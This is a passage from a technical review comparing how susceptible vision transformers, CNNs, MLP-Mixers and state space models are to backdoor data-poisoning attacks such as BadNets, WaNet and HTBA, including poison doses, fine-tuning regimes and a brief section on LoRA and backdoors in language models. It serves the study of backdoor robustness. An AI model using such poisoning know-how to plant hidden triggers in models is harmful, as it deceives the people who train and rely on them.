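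The fine-tuning column shows only CIFAR-10, but Doan and colleagues' results on other datasets were similar. Across five networks and three datasets, the lowest attack success rate was 98.27%, for DeiT on GTSRB's traffic signs. The team probably trained all the weights, not just the final layer, because even VGG11 classified 98% of clean traffic signs correctly, which would be hard with unadjusted ImageNet features.

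The columns differ in much more than the training regime. For example, ViT-Base has about 86 million weights, while DeiT-tiny has fewer than 6 million. We therefore can't conclude from the table alone that the regime changed the ranking.

The last two columns are the easiest to compare, since they share a dataset and a CNN. ResNet18's ASR was 5 points higher with fine-tuning than from scratch, while DeiT's was 73 points higher. GTSRB shows the same pattern. Judging from Lee and colleagues' averages, WaNet succeeded on about 74% of images with ResNet18 and 14% with DeiT-tiny. Doan and colleagues measured 99.7% with ResNet18 and 98.3% with DeiT. Pretraining would explain this pattern if a transformer has trouble learning the warp without it and a CNN does not. But Doan and colleagues may also have used up to twice as much poison and a larger DeiT.

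The attack may also have been easier. Doan and colleagues describe only warped images with changed labels. If they left out the correctly labelled images that WaNet's "noise mode" adds to training, their networks could have reached nearly 100% attack success by learning pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp.

### What a frozen backbone measures

The frozen-backbone result differs from the other two in a more basic way, because the poison cannot change the features. Let $f(x)$ be the feature vector that the backbone computes from image $x$. The final layer gives class $k$ the score

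$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias it learns for that class. In a single-source attack with source class $s$ and target class $t$, let $m(x) = z_t(x) - z_s(x)$ be the target's lead over the source. Adding the trigger changes this lead by

$$m(T(x)) - m(x) = (w_t - w_s)\cdot\big(f(T(x)) - f(x)\big).$$

The biases cancel. If the network classifies a clean source image correctly, $m(x)$ is negative, and the attack works only if the trigger raises it above zero and no third class scores higher than the target.

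Training can adjust $w_t$ and $w_s$ but not $f(T(x)) - f(x)$, which pretraining has fixed. If the backbone gives a warped image of a mountain bike the same features as the original, the difference is zero and no choice of weights can create a backdoor. The difference also needs to point in a similar direction for most images, because the final layer has only one vector $w_t - w_s$ for all of them. A low ASR therefore mainly means that the pretrained features do not preserve the trigger in a usable form. The same network might learn the trigger easily if training could change its features.

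ImageNet has about 1,200 training images of mountain bikes, and Subramanya and colleagues added 600 poisoned images to the training data. Suppose the 600 are warped mountain bikes labelled "iPod", and the backbone cannot distinguish them from the clean ones. The final layer can then do no better than give every mountain bike a probability of $600/1800$, or one third, of being an iPod. It would still label them all "mountain bike", and the attack would fail completely. If the backbone can partly distinguish the two groups, the final layer will label some warped bikes "mountain bike" and some clean bikes "iPod".

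ViT-Base shows signs of this kind of overlap. After the WaNet attack, it classified 63.2% of clean source images correctly, compared with 77.4% after HTBA, which does not relabel any source images. If all the additional errors went to the target class, about 14% of source images would count as successes for WaNet even without the warp, accounting for a third of its 41.8% ASR. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes would not reveal the problem, because the source class makes up only a thousandth of the test images. ViT-Base's overall accuracy was slightly higher after the attack than before it.

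The ASR also depends on how far the final layer's training has progressed. Subramanya and colleagues trained it for ten epochs at the same learning rate for every network. Gradient descent changes $w_k$ in proportion to the features, so if one network's features are $c$ times as large as another's, its weights grow about $c$ times as fast early in training. The trigger's effect on the features is also $c$ times as large, so after the same number of steps the trigger changes $m$ by about $c^2$ times as much. If ten epochs were too few for the final layers to converge, the scale of the features could explain some of the difference between architectures.

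Differences in pretraining could matter even more. Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled pictures, which encourages them to produce similar features for slightly different versions of the same picture. Pretraining with stronger geometric distortions could make a backbone less sensitive to WaNet's warp, whatever its architecture. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been pretrained with different augmentation, but reply that poisoning the training data produces "an entirely new model". In their main experiment only the final layer is new, so this reply is weaker than it would be if they had trained from scratch.

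They also suggest comparing transformers with one another, because these models share a training framework and augmentation. Under the WaNet attack, the attack success rate was 41.8% for ViT-Base, 29.3% for CaiT and 27.4% for ViT-Small. CaiT and ViT-Small are both below ResNet50's 32.2%, so the transformer's lead in the frozen-backbone column depends on choosing ViT-Base.

ResNet50's exact figure of 32.22% fits an average over nine pairs but not ten. CaiT's BadNets figure doesn't fit ten either. If a tenth pair is missing, including it would put ResNet50's average between 29% and 39%, still below ViT-Base and possibly below CaiT.

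With full fine-tuning, the features depend on weights $\theta$ that training can change, and the trigger's effect becomes

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot\big(f_\theta(T(x))-f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Fine-tuning lets the network enlarge the feature difference as well as learn to use it. This could explain why a warp that works less than half the time on frozen features works nearly 100% of the time after fine-tuning, although Doan and colleagues also used far more poisoned data.

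Changing pretrained features may lower clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, Doan and colleagues' ViT had a clean accuracy of 77.5% after WaNet and 86.5% after BadNets, while BiT had 75.9% and 81.0%. ResNet18's clean accuracy was almost the same after both attacks. Learning the warp may have damaged useful features in the more heavily pretrained networks, but different training settings for the two attacks could also have caused the differences.

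### The same two networks on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues also tested pretrained DeiT-tiny and ResNet18 models on ImageNet. Their results for BadNets and the blended trigger allow a comparison within one study. The table gives ASR in per cent.

| Training and dataset | BadNets, ResNet18 | BadNets, DeiT-tiny | Blend, ResNet18 | Blend, DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99.4 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
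| From scratch, GTSRB | 100 | 99.98 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| Pretrained, ImageNet | 75.9 | 95.5 | 98.6 | 92.2 |

The ranking reverses on both attacks. When the models are trained from scratch, ResNet18 is very slightly ahead on BadNets and DeiT-tiny is slightly ahead on Blend. On ImageNet, DeiT-tiny leads by 19.6 points on BadNets and ResNet18 leads by 6.4 points on Blend.

The reversal matters less because the networks trained from scratch were almost tied. On CIFAR-10 their attack success rates differ by 0.6 points for BadNets and 1.7 for Blend, and all four rates are too close to 100% to show much about which network is more susceptible. The drops in success rate are more informative. BadNets' success rate fell by 24 points on ResNet18 but only 4 on DeiT-tiny, while Blend's fell only on DeiT-tiny.

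Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern with pretrained networks on ImageNet. Their DeiT-T beat ResNet-18 by 4.8 points on the aligned 16-pixel square and trailed it by 7.7 on the stronger blend. Lee and colleagues seem to support the view that transformers are less susceptible, and Yuan and colleagues the view that it depends on the trigger, but their rankings match when both use pretrained versions of these networks on ImageNet. Most of the conflict comes from experiments that differ in both training and data.

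The difference can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the dataset and image resolution also changed. At a different resolution, a trigger patch can cover a different share of the image and line up differently with the tiles a transformer divides it into. ImageNet also has far more training images than CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, so the same poisoning rate produces far more poisoned images.

Doan and colleagues' BadNets results help separate these influences because they used pretrained networks on the small datasets. Their DeiT had an ASR 0.7 points higher than ResNet18's on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points higher on GTSRB. We would expect DeiT to lead if pretraining helps it learn the trigger, but these leads are much smaller than the 19.6-point lead on ImageNet. Either their attack was too strong to show the difference, or the large gap depends on something about ImageNet or how Lee and colleagues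 fine-tuned on it.

### When the network already knows the classes

One such difference is that some networks had already learned the task before they were poisoned, because they were both pretrained and poisoned on ImageNet. *Checkerboard* (2026) fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained backbones on 100 of ImageNet's classes, and describes these experiments as tests of continued training rather than transfer to new categories. Lee and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues also used ImageNet-pretrained networks in their ImageNet experiments. Doan and colleagues' networks, however, had to adapt to new datasets while they learned the trigger.

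The usual training loss shows why this could matter. For an image with label $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the label. A clean image that the network already classifies with 90% confidence contributes only 0.1 in absolute value. A poisoned image contributes almost 1, because the pretrained network has no reason yet to believe the false label.

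Suppose that 10% of the images are poisoned and that the network gives the correct labels of the clean images an average probability of 0.75. If each image contributes 1 minus the probability of its training label, then for every 100 images the clean ones contribute $90 \times 0.25 = 22.5$ and the poisoned ones about 10, so the poison accounts for about 31% of the total. With a new final layer that starts by giving 1,000 classes equal probability, every image contributes almost 1 and the poison accounts for only 10%. The calculation ignores how the gradients combine inside the network, but it suggests that poison could have much more influence on the first updates when the network has already been trained on the classes.

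Pretraining may affect the two families differently. Some pretraining recipes use label smoothing, which trains a network not to be fully confident even when it is right. Clean images then keep producing larger gradients during ordinary fine-tuning, so poisoned images have less influence on the weight updates. DeiT's standard recipe includes label smoothing, while many older ResNets were trained without it. If one is easier to backdoor early in fine-tuning, the difference could therefore reflect confidence as well as architecture.

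### How much training the poison gets

Fine-tuning also varies greatly in length. Yuan and colleagues used one epoch, while Karayalçin and colleagues, in their tests of DeiT-S and Swin-S, used 5 for BadNets and 20 for WaNet. Epoch counts alone are misleading because the datasets differ in size. With 10% of ImageNet poisoned, one epoch includes roughly 120,000 poisoned images. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, so at the same poison rate, 5 epochs include 50,000 poisoned images and 20 epochs include 200,000, counting repeats.

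Yuan and colleagues' networks were trained on more than twice as many poisoned images in one epoch as Karayalçin and colleagues' networks were in five. The learning rate of $10^{-5}$ is a better reason than the single epoch to call Yuan and colleagues' training light. Subramanya and colleagues trained their final layers on only 6,000 poisoned images over ten epochs.

A simple model shows how training length can trade off against trigger strength. Suppose that a trigger of strength $\alpha$ changes the features by $\alpha d$, where $d$ is the same for every image. Early in training, after $N$ poisoned images at learning rate $\eta$, the difference $w_t-w_s$ will have grown in the direction of $d$ by an amount roughly proportional to $\eta N \alpha$. If the attacker then uses a trigger of strength $\beta$ at test time, the target's lead changes by about

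$$C\,\eta\, N\,\alpha\,\beta\,\lVert d\rVert^2,$$

where $C$ is a constant. In this approximation, halving the trigger's strength in training has the same effect as halving the number of poisoned images the network sees.

Yuan and colleagues' DeiT-T had an ASR of 21% with the blended cartoon at $\alpha=0.02$ and 91% at $\alpha=0.04$. If the model is roughly right, just one more epoch at $\alpha=0.02$ would raise the 21% to about 91%. ResNet-18 was already at 95%, so the gap of more than 70 points between the two networks, the most striking difference in the study, would almost disappear. This prediction needs testing before anyone relies on it, because real fine-tuning changes the features and a DeiT may not respond to the cartoon in proportion to its strength.

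Yuan and colleagues used the same training settings for the ResNets and the DeiTs, which is sensible, but a learning rate that changes a ResNet considerably in one epoch may hardly change a DeiT. On the fainter blend, the ResNets lost up to 10 points of clean accuracy and the DeiTs lost less than one, which suggests that the ResNets had changed much more.

Karayalçin and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained for long enough to make each attack succeed, because they wanted to study how working backdoors operate. Their training lengths suggest that WaNet needed more training than BadNets on both DeiT-S and Swin-S. But because they adjusted the training until each attack worked, the final ASR can't be used to rank the networks. A ranking would have to compare how long each network took to reach a given ASR.

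*Checkerboard* is useful for this comparison because it trained all the weights of its three backbones with the same settings for 100 epochs and averaged five runs. Long training should reduce the advantage of a network that only learns a trigger sooner. The paper poisoned 520 images, so each network processed poisoned images 52,000 times, about as many as in Karayalçin and colleagues' BadNets experiment. However, the three networks started from different pretrained weights, and using the same fine-tuning settings cannot remove differences from pretraining.

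### Changing the training without changing the architecture

*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) tested the effect of pretraining while holding the architecture fixed. It trained one ConvNeXt-tiny, a modern CNN, from scratch and fine-tuned another that had been pretrained on ImageNet. Both versions used the same two classes and the same periodic trigger, a repeating pattern over the image. The attack was meant to make the network classify slot machines as Australian terriers.

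Trained from scratch, ConvNeXt-tiny needed only one randomly chosen poisoned image to reach an ASR of 50%. Pretraining made it "slightly more resistant", though the attack remained strong. The network's ordinary mistakes on clean images cannot explain the 50%. It classified more than 90% of clean images correctly, so if the two classes had equal numbers of test images, it misclassified at most 20% of clean slot machines. However, the pattern might have made slot machines harder to recognise, and with only two classes, every such mistake counts as a success for the attacker.

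The direction of this effect differs from the WaNet comparison, where attack success rates for both DeiT and ResNet18 were higher with pretraining than from scratch. Pretraining could plausibly have either effect. It gives a network good features for the real objects, so the network relies less on the trigger, but it can also provide features that detect the trigger. ConvNeXt could learn this trigger, a repeating pattern, from one image, so better detection could add little.

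The pretrained ConvNeXt was fine-tuned with the procedure of Saha and colleagues, whose main experiments trained only the last layer of AlexNet. If the ConvNeXt experiment did the same, it compared a network whose features could all change during training with one whose features were fixed. The extra resistance might then come from the frozen backbone rather than from pretraining. Separating the two effects would also require fine-tuning all the pretrained network's weights.

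Subramanya and colleagues also found that different training changed the results for a single architecture. When they dropped the tokens with the highest heat-map values while training ViT-Base, the ASR of HTBA without any test-time defence was 42.0%, compared with 61.4% after ordinary training. They attribute the reduction to regularisation, meaning that the network learned to depend less on small regions. The 19-point reduction is about as large as the difference between ViT-Base and ResNet18 on the same attack.

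However, the two results being compared may be averages over different sets of pairs. The reported accuracy on clean source images for the network trained with dropped tokens is 88.33%, which fits an average over six pairs but not ten. HTBA's success varies so much between pairs that a different selection could account for much of the 19-point difference. A related version covered the most influential region with a black square during training. Its figures are consistent with all ten pairs, and its ASR fell by only 2.4 points.

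There is less evidence about the effect of the pretraining objective. *BadRes* attributed BEiT's resistance to patches to its pretraining with hidden tiles, but BEiT and an ordinary ViT can also differ in their training data and fine-tuning. A cleaner experiment would pretrain copies of the same ViT on the same pictures with different objectives, such as predicting labels or filling in hidden tiles, and then fine-tune them all on the same poisoned data. Isolating the effect of the amount of pretraining data would likewise require copies of the same model that differ only in that amount. Comparing Doan and colleagues' BiT and ViT does not show what would happen to either with less data.

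### Training only part of the network's weights

Between a frozen backbone and full fine-tuning lies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that is popular for large transformers. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a restricted change to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is 768×768, $B$ could be 768×8 and $A$ 8×768. Training then adjusts about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. The features can change, but only in a few directions for each matrix.

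*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on language models. LoRA resisted backdoors much better, by up to 30%, on tests of sentiment and of whether two questions mean the same thing, but the two methods were about equal on a test of grammatical acceptability. Both performed consistently on text without the trigger, so the networks trained with LoRA had still learned the task.

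However, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the attacker used no trigger and wanted only to reduce accuracy, and the gap grew with the amount of poisoned data. Restricting the update, as LoRA does, can evidently make a trigger harder to learn without making the network robust to bad data in general.

These numbers come from language models, so they are weak evidence about how image triggers such as WaNet or a white square would behave. But the comparison keeps the model fixed, and changing only the fine-tuning method has a large effect on the backdoor. A vision study that used LoRA on a ViT and full fine-tuning on a ResNet might therefore find the ViT more robust because of the fine-tuning method. The frozen-backbone formula suggests that LoRA should matter least when pretrained features already preserve the trigger well, and most when the network has to develop new features to detect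 it.

### Equal recipes

Unequal training was also a problem in earlier research on adversarial examples, where initial comparisons seemed to show that vision transformers resisted attacks better than CNNs. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared DeiT-S with the similarly sized ResNet-50 after aligning their training recipes. It found that CNNs could be as robust as transformers to adversarial attacks if they were trained with the transformers' recipe.

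Equal training did not remove every difference, as the transformers still did better on images unlike those in the training data. Bai and colleagues attributed this mainly to the transformers' architecture. Their study therefore gives no reason to assume that equal training would remove differences in backdoor susceptibility. It does show that a difference between two networks trained with different recipes is weak evidence about their architectures until someone repeats the comparison with the same recipe.

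A fair comparison of backdoor attacks has to match two training recipes across the networks, one for pretraining and one for training on the poisoned data. Yuan and colleagues used the same settings for the poisoned epoch but started from each network's official weights. ResNet-50's clean accuracy before the attack was 76.13%, which matches the original ResNet-50 weights in PyTorch's model library. Those weights come from a fairly simple recipe, whereas DeiT's uses much heavier augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area.

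The effect of CutMix on a patch trigger is hard to predict. A network trained with it has seen many pasted rectangles, so it may be better at detecting one. But it has also learned to weight a pasted region by its size, so it should give little weight to a square that covers half a per cent of the picture. A ResNet with the same pretraining could therefore be more or less susceptible than the one Yuan and colleagues tested.

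Augmentation during poisoned training could also affect the two families differently. *Checkerboard* adds its triggers before augmenting the images, so random cropping can move or resize them, and a white square can lose its alignment with a ViT's tiles. If an experimenter adds the square after cropping, it stays aligned in every training image. Two studies could therefore report the same trigger position, poison rate and learning rate but train the transformer on very different triggers.

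PyTorch's library now also has ResNet-50 weights from a heavier training recipe, which reach about 81% clean accuracy. Running Yuan and colleagues' attacks on both sets of weights would test the effect of the pretraining recipe on a fixed architecture. If the newer weights gave results closer to DeiT-S's on the white square and faint cartoon triggers, the recipe would explain part of a difference that Yuan and colleagues attribute to self-attention.

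## Whether self-attention itself raises susceptibility

A DeiT and a ResNet differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of self-attention. Changing only the attention layers is more informative, and Subramanya and colleagues did this with ViT-Small. They trained one copy in its standard form on clean ImageNet. In the other copy, they replaced the attention layers with ResMLP's cross-patch layers, which mix information between patches using the same weights for every image. They then attacked both copies. The table gives attack success rates and clean accuracy in per cent.

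| | ViT-Small with attention | ViT-Small with MLP layers | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ASR | 69.0 | 54.4 | 14.6 |
| HTBA, ASR | 56.2 | 37.4 | 18.8 |
| WaNet, ASR | 27.4 | 20.4 | 7.0 |
| Clean accuracy before the attack | 78.2 | 72.7 | 5.5 |

This is the best evidence that attention makes a network easier to backdoor. Both copies split the image into tiles, keep a class token and encode each tile's position, so none of these features alone can explain the fall in ASR.

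### What else changed with the attention

The replacement also made the network smaller. ViT-Small has tokens of length 384, and each attention layer has four 384×384 matrices (the three in the attention formula and one that combines the results of the parallel heads), or about 590,000 weights. A single linear layer across 197 tokens (196 tiles and the class token) has $197^2$, or about 39,000. Over 12 blocks, the difference is about 6.6 million weights, or 30% of the standard network's 22 million.

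A smaller network might preserve less of everything in the image, including the trigger. The drop in clean accuracy fits this explanation, but the BadNets results for ViT-Base are evidence against it. ViT-Base has about four times as many weights as ViT-Small, yet its ASR on BadNets was only 0.6 points higher, so having 30% fewer weights is unlikely to explain the 14.6-point drop. This argument is weaker for HTBA, where ViT-Base's ASR was 5.2 points higher than ViT-Small's. It fails for WaNet, where the difference was 14.4 points, so the 7-point drop on WaNet could easily be an effect of size.

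Subramanya and colleagues suggest that attention lets a few trigger tokens dominate the others, which is difficult with fixed mixing weights. If this were the whole explanation, removing attention should matter much less for WaNet, because its warp changes the entire image rather than a small group of tokens. ASR does fall by the fewest percentage points on WaNet, but as a share of the original ASR the fall is 26%, compared with 21% on BadNets and 33% on HTBA. The MLP version may carry less fine detail to its last layer, whether the detail is in one tile or all of them.

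The position of the patch could also explain why HTBA lost more than BadNets when the attention was removed, provided that the BadNets patch stayed in one position. In the original HTBA, Saha and colleagues placed the patch at random positions. In an MLP layer, the weight $M_{ij}$ depends on which tile $j$ contains the trigger, so moving the patch can change its effect on the features considerably. Attention weights depend largely on what the tile contains, so they may change less. The final layer would have more trouble using a trigger whose effect varied with position. Repeating HTBA with a fixed patch would test this explanation.

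The experiment also gives little evidence about how easily attention layers learn a trigger, because Subramanya and colleagues froze the backbones. Full fine-tuning on the poisoned data could train an attention layer to give the trigger more weight, but it could also train an MLP layer to pass on whatever appears in the trigger's usual tile. Results from frozen backbones can't show which layer would learn faster.

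### Why ResMLP has an even lower success rate

The MLP version of ViT-Small is still not especially hard to backdoor. On both patch attacks, its ASR is slightly higher than ResNet50's (by 2.0 points on BadNets and 2.6 on HTBA) and far higher than ResMLP's, even though ResMLP mixes tiles in the same way.

On BadNets, ResMLP's attack success rate (ASR) is 42.0 points lower than ViT-Small's, and replacing attention accounts for 35% of that difference. On HTBA, ResMLP's ASR is 33 points lower, and replacing attention accounts for 57%. Something other than replacing attention must account for the remaining 65% on BadNets and 43% on HTBA.

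Poor features in general probably don't explain ResMLP's low ASR on BadNets. ResMLP's clean accuracy is 74.8%, about a point above ResNet50's, but its ASR is barely half as high. It is also about two points more accurate than the MLP version of ViT-Small, whose ASR is twice ResMLP's. Losing accuracy may still have lowered ViT-Small's ASR when its attention was replaced, but accuracy does not determine ASR across these networks.

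Subramanya and colleagues name three differences that they left in place. ResMLP has no class token, adds no positional information to its tokens, and replaces normalisation with a simpler operation. A ViT normalises each token $x$ by computing

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. ResMLP uses only $\gamma \odot x + \beta$. Normalisation brings all tokens to a similar scale, which would strengthen a trigger whose token is unusually small and weaken one whose token is unusually large. It is hard to say in advance which applies to a given patch.

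The missing class token could explain ResMLP's lower ASR on BadNets only in combination with something else in the network. A network without a class token usually averages its final tokens, so a patch that affects only a few of 196 tokens has little influence on the average. But the ResNets also average over positions, and their ASR is about twice ResMLP's.

ResMLP's resistance also seems limited to patches. Its ASR on WaNet was 27.8%, slightly above the standard ViT-Small's and 7.4 points above the MLP version's. Generally insensitive features would not easily explain this result. ResMLP's pretraining may also have differed, which would affect all its scores.

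### Other networks that mix tiles without attention

MLP-Mixer, like the related ResMLP, combines information across tiles with fixed learned weights. If attention were the main cause of susceptibility, MLP-Mixer should usually have a lower ASR than a ViT. The supplement by Nagaonkar and colleagues has the results to check this on ImageNet and on EPIC, an audio dataset. The ImageNet results use their own attack, which applies a matrix factorisation to the image and swaps some rows and columns. Swapping more of them makes the trigger stronger. The table gives ASR in per cent.

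| Data and attack | ViT | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 80 swaps | 46.8 | 38.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 swaps | 54.0 | 40.0 |
| ImageNet, 150 swaps | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| EPIC, BadNets | 87.1 | 94.5 |
| EPIC, WaNet | 55.8 | 81.3 |
| EPIC, Refool | 80.7 | 93.6 |

On ImageNet, MLP-Mixer was harder to backdoor than the ViT when the trigger was weaker, but not with 150 swaps. On the audio data, it was easier to backdoor under all three standard attacks, by 25 points with WaNet. In *BadScan*, Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues (2024) also found MLP-Mixer less robust than ViT-S in five of six comparisons using BadNets, WaNet and Refool. They measured robustness with a ratio of accuracies instead of ASR, and used a poison ratio of 0.33, far higher than in most of the other experiments.

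These comparisons are less controlled than the replacement in ViT-Small, since MLP-Mixer and a ViT differ in more than their mixing layers. But given these results, it is hard to argue that networks without attention are generally safer. ResMLP's low ASR seems more likely to come from that particular network, or from how Subramanya and colleagues tested it, than from MLP mixing in general.

### Adding a state space module

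If attention matters because it can carry a trigger's influence across the whole image, other mechanisms that do the same might also raise susceptibility. A state space module goes through the tokens in order and keeps a running summary that each token updates. In its basic form,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current token, $h_t$ the summary and $y_t$ the output. In Vim, the update depends on the content of the token, so a trigger can have more influence than its size would suggest, as it can with attention. Vim goes through the sequence in both directions, which lets the trigger affect tokens before and after it.

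Lee and colleagues compared Vim with MambaOut, which has similar gated blocks but no state space module. On ImageNet, BadNets had an ASR of 99.2% on Vim and 35.3% on MambaOut. With the blended trigger, the figures were 86.4% and 73.3%. The difference is much larger for the BadNets patch (64 points) than for the blended trigger (13 points). This would make sense if the module helps the attack by spreading a local signal, because a blended trigger already covers the image.

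Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned MambaOut for ten epochs and Vim for only three, so too few passes through the poisoned data are an unlikely reason for MambaOut's low ASR. With equal training, the gap might have been even larger. But if the learning rate or the pretraining suited MambaOut badly, seven more epochs would not necessarily make up for it. BadNets also barely worked on MambaOut when it was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so the low ASR is not limited to one dataset.

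Vim and MambaOut differ in more than the state space module. Vim keeps the same grid of tokens throughout, as a ViT does, while MambaOut shrinks the grid in stages, as a ResNet does. A closer equivalent of the ViT-Small experiment would remove the module from Vim and repeat the pretraining.

ResNet18, which has no state space module, also learned these triggers in Lee and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet its ASR was 75.9% with BadNets, about 41 points above MambaOut's, and with the blended trigger it was higher than Vim's. The difference between Vim and MambaOut may therefore be due more to something unusual in MambaOut than to Vim's state space modules. Model size also complicates the comparison, because Lee and colleagues found a lower ASR on Vim-s, a larger version of Vim with the same kind of module.

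VMamba also uses state space modules, but Nagaonkar and colleagues conclude that it was the least susceptible of the architectures they tested, which included ResNets, a ViT and MLP-Mixer. With 150 swaps on ImageNet, its ASR was 40%, compared with 78.8% for the ViT and 96.2% for both ResNets. With 80 or 100 swaps, MLP-Mixer's ASR was slightly lower than VMamba's. These results suggest that state space modules don't reliably make networks easy to backdoor. They conflict with the Vim results, possibly because VMamba scans the image differently or because the attacks were different.

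### Residual connections

Another component that might preserve a trigger is the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. If $F_l$ is the operation in block $l$, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(x_l).$$

A signal in the early layers can therefore reach the end of the network without passing through every operation. Wu and colleagues suggest that this amplifies backdoors, based on a measure called the backdoor activation ratio. They computed it for VGG19, a ResNet18 variant and ConvNeXt-tiny with 1% of the training data poisoned.

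To compute it, they run a set of images through the network, half of them clean and half poisoned. For each neuron in a layer, they select the $k$ images that activate it most and record what share of them are poisoned. The layer's score is the largest share found for any neuron:

$$\mathrm{BAR}_l = \max_{n \in l} \frac{\#\{\text{poisoned images among the top } k \text{ for neuron } n\}}{k}.$$

A score of 1 means that at least one neuron's strongest responses were all to poisoned images. A neuron unaffected by the trigger should score about 0.5, but the maximum over a layer can be much higher by chance. With $k=10$, for example, a layer of 512 independent neurons unaffected by the trigger would almost certainly contain one that scores at least 0.9. The measure is therefore informative only if $k$ is large enough.

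Wu and colleagues found that the scores varied widely for VGG19, and were sometimes very low even in its last layers, but were more stable for the other two networks. VGG19 is the only one of the three without residual connections. The scores also closely followed ASR. The measure is therefore a reasonable check on whether a backdoor has formed, but it does not identify the cause, because a network that has not learned the trigger will not have neurons that respond to it.

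The attack success rates only partly support the idea that residual connections amplify backdoors. As expected, attacks whose triggers change from image to image did poorly on VGG19, which has no residual connections. But BadNets had its highest success rate on VGG19, which should not happen if residual connections amplify every kind of backdoor. They may mainly preserve faint signals that would otherwise fade over many layers.

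VGG16 showed the same pattern in Subramanya and colleagues' experiments, where WaNet reached an ASR of only 12.8%. But WaNet almost always succeeded on the VGG11 that Doan and colleagues fine-tuned, so VGG networks do not always resist it. VGG networks also differ from ResNets in other ways, and Wu and colleagues describe their observations as preliminary.

Their benchmark includes ViT-B/16, but this analysis does not. Even if they are right about the effect of residual connections, it could not easily explain a gap between ViTs and ResNets, since both have them. ResMLP also has them, yet its ASR on patches is low. Residual connections are more likely to explain why VGG and ResNet often behave differently, and therefore why the choice of CNN affects the apparent gap between families.

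### How much of the gap attention can explain

In the ViT-Small experiment, the standard model is more susceptible to patch triggers than ResNet50, by 16.6 points on BadNets and 21.4 on HTBA. Replacing its attention removes 88% of that gap on both attacks. The gap with ResNet18 is smaller, and the replacement makes ViT-Small less susceptible than ResNet18. As a rough estimate, the effect of attention is therefore large enough to account for most of the gap between this transformer and the two ResNets on patch attacks, at least with a frozen backbone.

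The 88% is probably too high if the MLP version's smaller size and lower accuracy also reduced its ASR. It could also be too low, because an MLP layer still connects every tile with every other, while a convolution connects only neighbouring positions. If connecting distant tiles itself raises susceptibility, replacing attention with convolutions would lower ASR further. MLP layers are the right substitute for testing whether it matters that the mixing weights depend on the image, but they are less suited to explaining the gap between transformers and CNNs.

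On WaNet there is no such gap to explain, because ViT-Small's ASR was already 4.8 points below ResNet50's with its attention intact. If attention raises ASR, as it did here, it also can't explain why DeiTs were harder to backdoor than ResNets with Yuan and colleagues' faint cartoon trigger, or in many of Lee and colleagues' attacks on networks trained from scratch. In those experiments, either attention lowered ASR or something else more than offset the increase.

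## Poison rate, clean accuracy and sampling error

The studies that disagree also used very different amounts of poison. Yuan and colleagues altered about 128,000 ImageNet images, more than 200 times the 600 that Subramanya and colleagues made for each attack. ASR depends on the amount of poison, so this difference alone could lead two studies to rank the same networks differently.

### Poison per class

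Those 600 poisons are a large share of a single source class, even though the overall poison rate is only 0.05%. In a BadNets attack, 32% of that class's pictures have the trigger and the false label if the attacker adds the 600 to the clean pictures, and 47% do if the 600 replace clean ones. An all-to-one attack at a 10% rate poisons only about 10% of each class.

To give all 999 other classes the same dose, an attacker would need 599,400 poisoned images, almost half as many as ImageNet contains.

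An all-to-one attack makes up for having fewer poisoned images per class because the network learns the same rule from all 128,000 poisoned images, whatever else they show. Neither the total number of poisoned images nor the number per class is therefore enough to describe the dose.

An experiment in the supplement by Subramanya and colleagues confirms that they used enough poison to teach a backdoor. They trained ViT-Small and ResMLP from scratch for 50 epochs, with the BadNets settings of their main experiments and five source-target pairs. ASR was 98.4% for ViT-Small and 89.2% for ResMLP, compared with 69.0% and 27.0% with frozen backbones. The lower figures in the main comparison therefore reflect the frozen features, and perhaps the short training, more than a shortage of poison.

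The same rate also means different things on different datasets:

| Dataset and attack | Poison rate | Poisoned images | Average per poisoned class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one source class | 0.05% | 600 | 600 |
| ImageNet, all-to-one | 10% | 128,000 | 128 |
| ImageNet, all-to-one | 1% | 12,800 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 1% | 500 | About 50 |
| TinyImageNet, all-to-one | 1% | 1,000 | 5 |
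| GTSRB, all-to-one | 0.1% | 39 | Under 1 |

If Zhu and colleagues spread their 1% of poisoned images evenly over ImageNet's classes, each class had only about 13, which may be why their two smaller ViTs did not learn the trigger.

### Measuring near the ceiling

A simple model shows how large a difference a high dose can hide. Suppose that ASR rises with the poison rate $\rho$ according to

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1 + (\rho_{50}/\rho)^k},$$

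where $\rho_{50}$ is the rate at which the attack works half the time and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Let $k$ be 3, and let $\rho_{50}$ be 0.5% for one network and 1% for another, so that the second needs twice as much poison. At a rate of 10%, both have an ASR of at least 99.9%, and they differ by less than 0.1 points. At a rate of 0.7%, their ASRs are 73% and 26%.

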